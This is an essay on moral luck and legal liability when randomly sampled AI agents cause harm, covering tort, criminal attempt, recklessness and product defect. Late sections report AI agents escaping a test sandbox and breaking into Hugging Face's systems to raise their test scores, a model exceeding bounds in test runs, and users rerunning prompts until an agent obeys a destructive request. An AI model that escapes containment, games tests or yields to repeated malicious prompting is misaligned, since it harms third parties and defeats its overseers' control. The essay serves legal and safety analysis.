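### What the unlucky should take on

A person can be right to respond to a bad outcome even if they aren't to blame for it. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Because he was driving, he will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a passenger beside him won't. Agent-regret involves wishing that one had acted otherwise, and may lead the person to offer compensation. People will try to comfort the driver, but they would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on.

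Susan Wolf goes further and describes a virtue that has no name but resembles generosity, a readiness to take more responsibility for the results of one's actions than others could fairly demand. If Wolf is right, a careless driver who kills a child should take more responsibility than an equally careless driver who kills no one, although both are equally to blame. Critics reply that this describes only part of what people think. Darren Domsky says people judge the unlucky driver to be more blameworthy, in addition to wanting him to blame himself more. Moore adds that if the driver should blame himself more, there is little reason left to deny that he is more to blame.

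Story (2022), in *Driving with the Machine*, applies agent-regret to automated tools. He rode in a Tesla that was driving itself while its owner supervised. The owner told him that he would feel "100% responsible" if he hit someone while not paying attention, and probably mostly responsible even if he had been paying attention. Story thinks this is the right attitude. He argues that even a blameless user should feel a special regret for having chosen to use the system, although, as such systems improve, users will be tempted to see themselves as spectators when something goes wrong.

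The employee at firm A who typed the prompt is in much the same position. The people who run a company can also act as Wolf recommends, even though the company itself has no feelings. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's founder spent a day helping car rental firms rebuild their bookings, whatever his share of the fault. A deployer that had tested its agent thoroughly, and could not have known about the deletions, should still help firm A recover its data and warn its other customers. An apology generated by the agent, like the one the Antigravity user received, does not replace that help, because it commits nobody to doing anything.

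Such conduct still depends on goodwill. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a firmer requirement, which they call strict moral answerability. In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's email might forward an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She would then owe the people affected an explanation even if she had done nothing wrong. She would be open to blame only if she could neither justify nor excuse what happened.

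Baum and colleagues argue that a person supervising an agent had an earlier chance to respond to the danger, when she decided what the agent could do and which precautions to take. This is their reply to a possible objection that nobody can answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Their account covers one person supervising an agent, so applying it to a company requires an extra step. But the deployer had the same kind of chance when it designed the agent. Under this approach, it would owe firm A an explanation even if a court found that it had taken reasonable care.

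### Why compensation can depend on the outcome

The law can require compensation, which goes much further than regret or an explanation. Firm A can sue for its $50,000 loss, while firm B ordinarily can't sue because it lost nothing. *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007) lists several ways luck affects tort liability. A driver may be less skilled than average, may happen to hit a pedestrian, and may hit one who is unusually easy to injure. Similarly, the deployer doesn't choose whether the agent deletes records worth $50,000 or $5 million.

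Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, asks whether such a system can be fair. Two drivers, named Fate and Fortune, both glance at a sale in a shoe shop window. Fortune looks back at the road and drives on. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. Waldron objects that this liability is out of all proportion to a moment's inattention. Such moments are very common, and Keating cites a 1970 US government study in which "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., with no accident in the previous five years, averaged at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. Waldron also considers whether one could defend the system as a kind of lottery, as the philosopher David Lewis did for criminal punishment.

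Keating answers that somebody has to bear the cost of Hurt's injury. Making Fate pay is harsh, but leaving the cost with Hurt, who did nothing wrong, would be less fair. Damages of this kind repair a loss and don't measure how bad Fate was. Keating agrees with Waldron that Fate has a complaint against all the other inattentive drivers who pay nothing, but he thinks liability insurance largely resolves this complaint. Every driver pays a premium, so those who take similar risks share the cost of the accidents.

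The amount careless parties pay therefore need not depend on luck, but the amount victims receive must. Suppose a rule charged the deployer $50 for each run, the expected loss, and paid that sum to whoever had faced the risk. Firms A and B would each receive $50, leaving firm A $49,950 short. If the payments from 1,000 runs went into a fund instead, they would total $50,000, enough to cover the one loss expected in that many runs. New Zealand similarly compensates personal injuries through a public scheme.

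Keating also distinguishes a "world of acts", in which accidents come from isolated encounters between strangers, from a "world of activities", in which an organisation repeats the same risk so often that harm is statistically certain. If a company makes enough Coke bottles, some will burst. He argues that strict liability is fairer than negligence in a world of activities, because it spreads the cost of accidents, including those that reasonable care could not have prevented, over everyone who benefits from the activity. Nagel had dismissed strict liability as morally irrational.

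A deployer with thousands of customers clearly belongs in the world of activities, so Waldron's objection has little force in its case. Fate's bill is enormous compared with his lapse, but the deployer repeats its omission on every run. Over a million runs, it would owe close to $50 million for about 1,000 losses. A start-up whose customers run the agent 100 times is more like Fate. It has about a 90% chance of owing nothing and a 10% chance of owing at least $50,000. Insurance could replace that risk with a premium of about $5,000 plus the insurer's costs.

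None of this requires believing that people deserve more blame when they are unlucky. A court can find that the deployer treated both firms equally badly and still award damages only to firm A.

### Chance inside a tool that somebody designed

In the philosophers' examples, the luck usually comes from outside the person being blamed, as when a child happens to be in the road as a driver passes. But the random draw that deleted firm A's records took place inside the deployer's product, and the deployer could have made a deletion ten times less likely for $2 a run. The deployer therefore had far more control over the odds of harm than the driver had over whether a child would be in the road.

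The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Michael Otsuka's view that an outcome can increase someone's blame only if they could have avoided all blame. He borrows a distinction between option luck, the result of a gamble that one could have foreseen and declined, and brute luck, which involves no such choice. The deployer had option luck because it could have added the step, and if it knew the odds, it accepted the gamble with its customers' data. An employee at firm A who had no reason to suspect that a disk-cleaning agent might delete customer records had only brute luck, so on Otsuka's view the loss adds nothing to their blame.

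Moore also says that "luck" in everyday speech usually means something freakish, such as a hurricane-force wind that deflects a bullet. A gunman who hits his target in ordinary weather can't say that he was unlucky. A deletion that happens once in 1,000 runs is rare, but the deployer can't treat it as a freak event, because the agent was working as the deployer had built it and the deployer should have expected ten deletions in 10,000 runs.

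These arguments show that the deployer had a real choice about the risk, but not that it matters whether the chance comes from the agent or from the outside world. Suppose the agent involved no randomness, and the deletions happened because 1 customer in 1,000 has an unusual folder layout. The deployer knew the overall rate but not which layout caused the problem. The luck would now lie in how a customer had arranged its disk, but the deployer would have made the same choice with the same knowledge for the same $2, so it would be strange to blame it less. Blame depends on how much the deployer could know about the odds and how easily it could change them. With a designed tool, it can usually know a lot about the odds and change them easily.

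Good oversight can also move the luck to an earlier stage. In the case of the email agent, Baum and colleagues point out that the research leader's luck now lies in whether her instructions, written when she couldn't foresee everything, cover the situations that later arise, rather than in whether the agent happens to act well in a particular case. The same is true of a deployer that writes a list of protected folders. One customer may keep its records in a listed folder and another in a folder that nobody thought of. The deployer can then no longer blame the random draw alone, because it chose what to list.

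### How people respond to chance outcomes

Judges and jurors may not reason like philosophers, so how people actually assign blame also matters. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment that closely resembles a sampled agent's choice. One player divided $10 between herself and a second player by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The first die usually gave her all the money, the second usually split it evenly, and the third usually gave it all to the other player. Her choice of die showed which result she wanted, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player could then raise or lower her winnings by up to $9. The second players committed in advance to a response for every combination of die and result.

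The second players responded more to the roll than to the first player's choice of die. On average, their response was $4.29 lower after a selfish roll than after a fair one, but only $1.47 lower when the first player had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Of the 30 second players, 11 responded to the roll alone, 14 responded to both the roll and the choice, and none responded to the choice alone. The other five gave the same response every time.

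In another version, the first player had to use a single die that made all three results equally likely. A selfish roll still lowered the response, but only by $2.17. People therefore took away about $2.12 more for a bad roll when the player had picked the die. This suggests that people hold someone more accountable for a chance result when that person chose the device that produced it, as the deployer chose to release the agent without the step. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents makes sense as a way to teach people to avoid them, which works only if people have some control over them. But punishment cost the second players nothing, and they were judging their own losses, as firm A would be and a judge would not.

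Deciding whether to deal with someone again may work differently. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a later, two-dice version of the game in which some players could switch partners instead of punishing. The researchers predicted that this decision would depend only on which die the partner had chosen, since intentions are a better guide to future behaviour than accidents. Firm B should reason the same way when it reconsiders its contract.

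Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people still judge a lucky person less harshly when they can compare her with an unlucky one. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, and Beth's is fine. In one group, 196 people each read about only one mother, and in another, 95 people read about both. They rated each mother they read about on four scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the effect of the outcome as a standardised difference, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

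| Judgment | Effect when people saw one case | Effect when people saw both | Share who rated the mothers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people saw both cases, most agreed with Zimmerman about blame, though many still wanted Anna punished more. Some may have wanted their two answers to look consistent. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they asked another group directly to compare the two mothers. In that group, 87% agreed that the mothers were equally to blame, and 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment.

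A further study with 566 participants helps explain why the outcome affects the judgments of people who see only one case. On average, those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59%, while those who read that he was fine put it at 47%. They rated the two mothers similarly for what they had known, but were more likely to say that Anna should have known the danger was high. Much of the extra blame therefore came from a belief that the accident had been more likely all along. Kneer and Machery accept that raising one's estimate after an accident can be reasonable, but point out that negligence depends on the probability at the time of the decision.

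An investigator can measure that probability for a sampled agent, so people don't have to guess it. A court that hears only firm A's story is like someone who reads only about Anna. The deployer could show the court the results of 10,000 reruns, 9,990 of which did no damage, and describe what happened at firm B. This should reduce the effect of hindsight, although Kneer and Machery's experiments didn't involve measured rates. It might not help the deployer, because the comparison would also show that the deployer had exposed every customer to a risk it could have cut by 90% for $2.

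Nobes et al. (2023) observe that most research on this subject varies people's intentions and the outcomes of their actions, but few studies look at negligence. That gap matters here because the deployer didn't intend to delete anything.

In experiments, people often judge the AI as well as the humans involved. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared car warning systems with and without AI. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system only if the system used AI, although they considered both kinds mere tools. Their ratings also depended on whether the warning had prevented an accident, so resultant luck affected their judgments in a case where the tool only gave advice.

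In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a case involving a user and an AI system. They rated the AI as much better able to foresee the outcome than the user (average scores of 67.9 and 38.1). In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In one of their studies, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

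If people judge the deployer in the same way, the deployer benefits when they blame the agent. Firm A's loss makes the agent look reckless, which may make the company that left out the confirmation step look less responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment in which participants who read about moral violations by AI thought worse of the AI but not of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that more for one party means less for another. If they are right, blaming the agent should not make the deployer any less responsible.

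## Applying criminal law when the same act may or may not do harm

Criminal law gives the outcome more weight than most of the philosophers above think it should. Someone who shoots at an enemy intending to kill commits murder if the enemy dies, but only attempted murder if the shot misses. When the act is carried out by an AI agent whose outputs are sampled, a prosecutor has to establish the mental state of the person behind the agent and whether harm followed.

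| What the person had in mind | Harm followed | By chance, no harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to cause harm | The completed crime, such as murder | An attempt |
| Knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | A crime of recklessness, such as manslaughter | Reckless endangerment, if someone's life or body was in danger |
| Neither | Usually no crime, though a grossly careless killing can be one | No crime |

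Random sampling can change which column a case falls in, but not which row, because people decide what to ask for and what risks to accept before the agent samples its first token.

### Meaning harm and failing by chance

Suppose that firm A has fired Paul and firm B has fired Nora. Paul and Nora still have working logins and want revenge, so each tells the same agent to destroy their former employer's customer records. The agent obeys such requests in 1 run in 20 and refuses the rest. It obeys Paul, which costs firm A $50,000, but refuses Nora, so firm B loses nothing.

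Paul has committed a crime, and Nora has probably committed an attempt. Many US states have drawn their law of attempts from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a person who intends a crime is guilty of attempting it once they take a "substantial step" towards it. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose", as when someone lies in wait for a victim. Some courts use an older test of how close the person came to succeeding. Nora's conduct would probably meet both tests, because once she had entered the prompt, she had done her part and only the agent's refusal protected firm B.

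If Nora had instead asked a chatbot that only gives advice how to wipe a database, she would still have had to log in and do it herself, so a court might well treat her question as mere preparation. Solicitation, the crime of asking someone else to commit a crime, wouldn't fit either, because under the code the request has to go to another person.

It wouldn't help Nora much to argue that the agent nearly always refuses, since the code judges attempters on the facts as they believed them to be. A man who tries to kill someone with an empty gun he thinks is loaded has still attempted murder. A judge can reduce the charge if the method was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person was dangerous, and measuring how often the method works would help the judge decide this. A method that works 1 time in 20 is dangerous, but one that works 1 time in 10 million may not be.

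A refusal alone doesn't prove that Nora meant harm. Models also refuse innocent requests, and people type alarming things as a joke or to test the safeguards. A prosecutor would want other evidence, such as the login she kept or messages about getting even.

Legal systems disagree about how much less severely to punish a failed attempt than a completed crime. The Model Penal Code grades them the same, except for the most serious felonies, where an attempt is graded one level lower. Its drafters reasoned that someone who tries and fails is about as dangerous as someone who succeeds. In California, an attempt usually carries half the prison term of the completed offence. German judges may reduce the sentence for an attempt but don't have to.

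The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is close to the Model Penal Code on this point. Intentionally damaging data can bring up to ten years in prison if the loss is at least $5,000, and the same maximum applies to an attempt that would have caused such a loss. Nora and Paul would therefore face the same maximum, although a judge could give Paul a longer sentence.

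### David Lewis's lottery over sentences

Where the sentences do differ, someone has to justify giving Paul more years in prison because of a random number. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis considers two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, but only Dee hits. They are equally wicked and dangerous. The law also can't deter success separately from attempts, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a further choice about whether to succeed.

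One possible justification for punishing successful attempts more severely is that success suggests greater determination. Lewis agrees that determined attempts deserve more punishment, but thinks success is poor evidence of determination. He points out that we wouldn't punish people by age even if older criminals turned out to be more determined on average.

He then offers a justification of his own. Imagine a court that punishes attempted murder with a risk of death equal to the risk the criminal imposed. A man who exposed his victim to an 80% chance of death draws from ten straws, eight of them fatal. Lewis calls this a penal lottery, and he changes it one step at a time:

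1. The criminal draws a straw after sentencing.
2. An official draws for him before the trial and keeps the result secret.
3. The official announces the result at once.
4. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that everyone takes the trial seriously.
5. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses if the real victim died.

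The last step is what courts already do. Lewis sees no important difference in justice between neighbouring steps, so if the open lottery is fair, current practice is fair too.

The lottery can be defended as fair because equally guilty people face equal odds. We accept lotteries as equal treatment when we must hand out a burden we can't divide, and criminals, unlike many conscripted soldiers, chose to take the risk. The obvious objection is that one man dies and another goes home. A student raised this against Lewis in a class discussion recorded in Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, and the teacher replied that people who lose money in an ordinary lottery have no complaint about fairness either. That reply seems weak, because a state lottery sells tickets to people who want the prize, while a court has to give each offender the punishment they deserve. Another student, in Pomona College's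 *Philosophy of Law* (2019), objected that Lewis shows at most that a lottery is acceptable and gives no reason to want one.

Lewis shared these doubts. He thought the defenders of the lottery had the better arguments, but that present practice probably wasn't just. He wrote, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

Lewis did see practical reasons for letting the outcome of the crime serve as the lottery. A court can seldom work out how likely a particular shot was to kill, and it can't re-enact the shooting with a real victim to find out. Neither problem arises with a sampled agent, because an investigator can rerun Nora's prompt on dummy records and count how often the agent obeys. Lewis noted that matching the risk would be comparatively easy if a criminal had connected a bomb to a quantum randomiser, and a sampled agent is much closer to that case than to a shooting.

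A court could then sentence people for the risk itself. Suppose an attempt earns two years in prison and success earns ten. If harm follows with probability p, the average sentence is

$$2 + 8p$$

At 1 in 20, this comes to 2.4 years. Under the hidden lottery, Nora serves two years and Paul serves ten. If both served 2.4 years, a large group of such offenders would spend the same total time in prison as under the lottery, and no one's sentence would depend on the draw. Anyone who defends their different sentences must therefore argue either that the loss itself deserves extra punishment, which is the dispute over moral luck, or that victims and the public would not accept equal sentences.

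### Rerunning a prompt until it does harm

Suppose Nora responds to the refusal by entering the same prompt again and again, which takes patience but no technical skill. Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the records. The chance that at least one run destroys them is 64% after 20 runs and 95% after 60. Angell and colleagues sampled thousands of answers to the same harmful requests and found that a model that looks safe on one try may eventually give a harmful answer.

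If the agent obeys on the 31st run, Nora can hardly call herself unlucky. She chose a procedure that was very likely to succeed, and chance affected only how long it took. Under the formula above, someone prepared to make 60 runs would receive an average sentence of 9.6 years, so persistence carries a heavy penalty even under the hidden lottery.

Nora's persistence is also evidence of what she wanted. Lewis lists persistence, careful planning and repeated tries among the marks of a wholehearted attempt. After a single prompt, Nora could say that she was curious or expected a refusal. That is hard to believe if the agent told her the command would destroy a company's records and she then entered it another thirty times, and harder still if she stopped as soon as the records were gone. Rewording the request to hide its purpose is even stronger evidence, because an innocent user has less reason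 to do it.

People also rerun prompts for ordinary reasons, such as a poor first result or a failed connection, so the number of runs alone is weak evidence. Some products retry automatically, and a log with 31 runs may result from a single click. An investigator should find out who or what started each run, how the agent replied in the previous one, and whether the user saw that reply.

A court would probably treat thirty tries in one evening as a single attempt and consider the number of tries in sentencing. Lewis discusses a related worry, that an offender who fails has nothing to lose by trying again if failure is punished as severely as success. He answers that two attempts should be punished more than one, whether or not either succeeds.

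Stopping after a refusal is no defence in itself. Under the Model Penal Code, people who abandon a crime voluntarily and completely have a defence, but those who give up because it proved harder than they expected do not. Nora might qualify if she had a change of heart and cancelled a run before the agent reached the records, but not if she merely stopped after the agent refused.

### Taking a risk without meaning harm

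Most people who run agents don't want to hurt anyone, but they can still commit a crime by being reckless. US courts worked out much of the relevant law in cases about guns and chance.

In 1940s Pennsylvania, 17-year-old James Malone proposed a game of "Russian poker" to 13-year-old William Long. According to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a case summary, Malone pointed a revolver with one cartridge at Long and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed Long. Malone said he hadn't meant any harm and had loaded the gun so that it wouldn't fire. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, the judge sentenced him to five to ten years, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 1946. The court put the danger at 60% or more, because three pulls without spinning the cylinder again reached three of the revolver's five chambers.

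If Malone had stopped after two pulls, Long would have lived. Under today's Model Penal Code, Malone would then have been guilty of reckless endangerment, which means putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. The maximum sentence for this misdemeanour is one year in prison, so the position of one cartridge could determine whether he received a short sentence or a long one.

In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), three men played Russian roulette after a day of drinking. Marshall and then Atencio aimed at his own head and pulled the trigger, but the gun did not fire. Stewart Britch took the next turn and died. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter convictions of the two survivors, although neither had fired the shot, because they had joined in the game and encouraged Britch to play. The court distinguished an earlier drag race case because the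 result of a race depends heavily on the drivers' skill, while the result of Russian roulette is a matter of luck.

Atencio and Marshall were guilty because they helped set up a game that relied on the revolver's cylinder. The same reasoning answers a deployer who might argue that a random number caused the harm and no person did, since Atencio and Marshall could have made that argument about the cylinder.

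No court has fixed how large the probability of harm must be. Under the Model Penal Code, the risk has to be substantial and unjustified, and ignoring it has to be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do. In *People v. Hall* (2000), about a skier who killed another man in a collision, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even if it is well below 50%, particularly when the possible harm is death. Its example was a revolver with one bullet and odds of one in six. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, describes a Californian case, *People v. Knoller*, in which a woman's two dogs killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that murder required her only to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life, not to know of a high probability of death, as the trial judge had thought. About thirty earlier near misses and minor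 attacks helped to show that she was aware of the danger.

A risk much smaller than that of Russian roulette can be enough for criminal liability if there is no good reason to take it. Suppose a deployer's agent handles hospital drug orders and makes a fatal error in 1 run in 1,000, and the deployer knows this but leaves out a $2 confirmation step. A single run is about 167 times less dangerous than one trigger pull on a six-chambered revolver with one bullet, but 182 runs together carry about the same chance of at least one death. Driving also kills people, about 1.3 per 100 million miles in the United States, but the risk per trip is tiny and the trips are useful. The deployer's risk per run is far higher, and it takes that risk only to save $2. If a patient died, a prosecutor would have a serious case for manslaughter, although a defence lawyer would reply that the risk to any one patient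 was small and that acting with statistical knowledge of harm is less culpable than aiming at a known victim.

The deployer of the disk-cleaning agent is less likely to be criminally liable, because endangerment offences generally protect people rather than files. The deployer may have been reckless towards both firms, but it probably committed no crime against either. Firm A would have to seek compensation instead.

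Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. A deployer that never tested its agent may have been careless without knowing of any particular danger, and civil courts normally handle such cases. The exceptions are grossly negligent killing and wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning the facts. If staff cancelled a test because they feared what it would show, a prosecutor could treat the company as though it had known of the danger.

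Convicting a company is difficult even with good evidence that it was aware of the risk. *Artificial Guilt?* recounts how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people. The prosecutors argued that executives knew about the fuel tank problem and put savings first, but the jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. A user who supervises an agent badly could likewise be easier to prosecute than the company that built it.

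### Acting through an innocent agent

People have long committed crimes through others who didn't know what they were doing. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece. Some days later, the nurse's young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder. The nurse and the child were innocent agents, and the law treated the mother as though she had given the poison herself.

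This doctrine fits someone like Paul, who used an agent with no guilty mind to destroy records. The mother's case is also relevant because the death happened in a way she hadn't planned. Similarly, if Paul's agent had deleted the records using an unusual series of commands that it would produce only once in a hundred runs, he would still have got the result he intended.

A court may not need the doctrine of innocent agency. An innocent agent is traditionally a person, and if a court treats an AI agent as a tool instead, someone who uses it to destroy records has destroyed them directly. A US appeals court treated an AI agent as an instrument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, which concerned a web browser that shops on a user's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held on the facts before it that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the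 website for the purposes of the CFAA. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Both routes require a human who intended the crime. The doctrine of innocent agency attributes one person's act to another who had a guilty mind, so it can't apply if nobody had one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a scenario with this problem. A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by hiring people online for small jobs that add up to a crime. Everyone involved may be innocent, because the workers don't know what they are part of, the user asked for nothing illegal, the developer didn't foresee the crime, and the agent can't have criminal intent.

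Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence in December 2021. He had told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had replied that this was "very wise". A friend who wrote those words to encourage him could have been guilty as an accessory, but no one at the company that ran the chatbot had written them or wanted him to kill her.

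A developer or deployer doesn't become an accomplice merely by selling an agent that some customers misuse. *Artificial Guilt?* compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote advertisements for prostitution and coached customers on getting them past moderators, and several of its executives went to prison or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The deployer of an agent that obeys 1 malicious request in 20 looks more like FedEx, unless it designed the product to attract people like Paul.

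### Proving intent after the Hugging Face intrusion

The absence of a guilty mind became a practical problem in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the system consisted of its own agents, whose cybersecurity skills it had been testing in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for material that would raise their test scores, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part in the attack, according to a complaint by California's attorney general.

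Dividing 700 by 1,200 doesn't give a usable harm rate, because the agents communicated with each other, so their runs weren't independent. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported 27 such incidents. Without the total number of tests, the 80 alleged incidents don't give a rate either, but they are better evidence that OpenAI was aware of the risk.

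The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that it would have been a crime for a person to knowingly do what these agents did. But the CFAA's basic offence is *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under the present law. Prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

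The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. But that substitution adds a guilty mind, which an AI agent doesn't have. A US company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job partly to benefit the company, because the law attributes the employee's state of mind to the company.

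In some of Anthropic's similar incidents, even a human employee might have had a defence. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation. A human tester who believed that wouldn't have known the facts that made the access unauthorised.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks that a company can claim ignorance only once, and that after several such attacks, another one is at least "knowing". How far this argument goes depends on how likely another attack is, because under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that a result will follow if they are aware that it is practically certain. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who ran the test once more under the same conditions would be taking a 21% risk, which is recklessness. Someone who ran it another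 43 times would be more than 99.99% sure of at least one incident. Even then, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that knowing an intrusion will happen somewhere, at some point, is the same as intentionally breaking into Hugging Face.

### Whether existing offences are enough

Lawyers who think current law is adequate can cite two cases in an August alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did damage without further instructions from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a CFAA claim against a carmaker whose remote software update caused unintended damage. The firm concludes that the law can apply to a company whether the blame falls on a "rogue AI" or human overconfidence.

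These cases show that a defendant can be liable for damage they never intended, but in both, somebody intended the access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. OpenAI, however, says it meant to keep its agents inside a test. A court would have to extend the two cases to cover an intrusion that no one intended, which may explain why most of the commentators Techdirt surveyed thought a violation unlikely. *Bowen* was also a civil case at an early stage, so the owner only had to allege intent, not prove it.

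State law offers prosecutors somewhat more. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a civil suit under California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes it to be accessed. That wording addresses the objection that the agents did the accessing, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly. The suit also relies on California's rule that a defendant can't blame an AI for acting autonomously. That rule doesn't remove the need to prove knowledge in a criminal case, because it covers claims by people who have suffered harm. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

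California's action against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is also a civil case. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring warnings for six weeks. He is seeking court orders and civil penalties, mainly on the theory that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's response that it takes the problem seriously and that the suit singles it out for a difficulty every major AI laboratory has identified. If the allegations are true, they fit recklessness well but don't show that OpenAI intended to break into anything.

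Others see a gap in the law that legislators should fill. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Two senators have already introduced a bill. Krook's proposals extend beyond hacking. He proposes strict liability for users who run risks that are common knowledge, offences for people who knowingly get around an agent's safeguards, and strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. He considers punishing the agents themselves impractical.

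The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Existing offences cover Paul, who wanted the records destroyed, Nora, who tried, and a deployer that knowingly risks patients' lives. They don't cover unintended computer intrusions well, because the CFAA covers reckless damage only when the access was intentional. Sampling didn't create that gap, since an agent that broke into Hugging Face on every run would raise the same difficulty if nobody at the company knew it would.

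Strict liability would close the gap, but unfairly. If two developers ran the same test with the same care and only one developer's agents escaped, only that developer would be a criminal. Chance would decide who was punished, as in Lewis's lottery, but unlike the participants in that lottery, neither developer would be culpable. An offence of recklessly exposing other people's systems to attack would be fairer. It would apply when a developer started a test knowing that the isolation was poor, whether or not the agents escaped. Prosecutors would still hear mostly about the escapes, since few outsiders learn of a dangerous test that does no harm, so the law would also have to require developers to report near misses.

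## Testing whether a chance failure is a product defect

Civil law routinely makes companies pay for damage from accidents they took care to avoid, even though punishing them for those accidents seems unfair. Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product owes compensation for the harm the defect causes, often without any proof that the company was careless. A product is legally defective if it is less safe than the law requires. If the two firms' agent is defective, the deployer may have to pay firm A's $50,000 regardless of what the deployer's staff knew. But judges developed these rules mostly for objects that are either faulty or sound, and the agent works properly in 999 runs out of 1,000.

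### Whether an agent is a product

In the United States, product liability traditionally covers physical goods, and software companies have often argued that they supply a service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) weakened that argument. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge was ruling on a request to dismiss the case and had not yet heard evidence, so the ruling didn't decide whether the app was defective.

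That distinction helps firm A, because a delete command expresses no ideas. But product liability, like negligence, generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, and a court may not count deleted data as damaged property.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective condition that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. If the bill passed, courts would still have to decide when a system that fails by chance is defective.

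### Manufacturing, design and warnings

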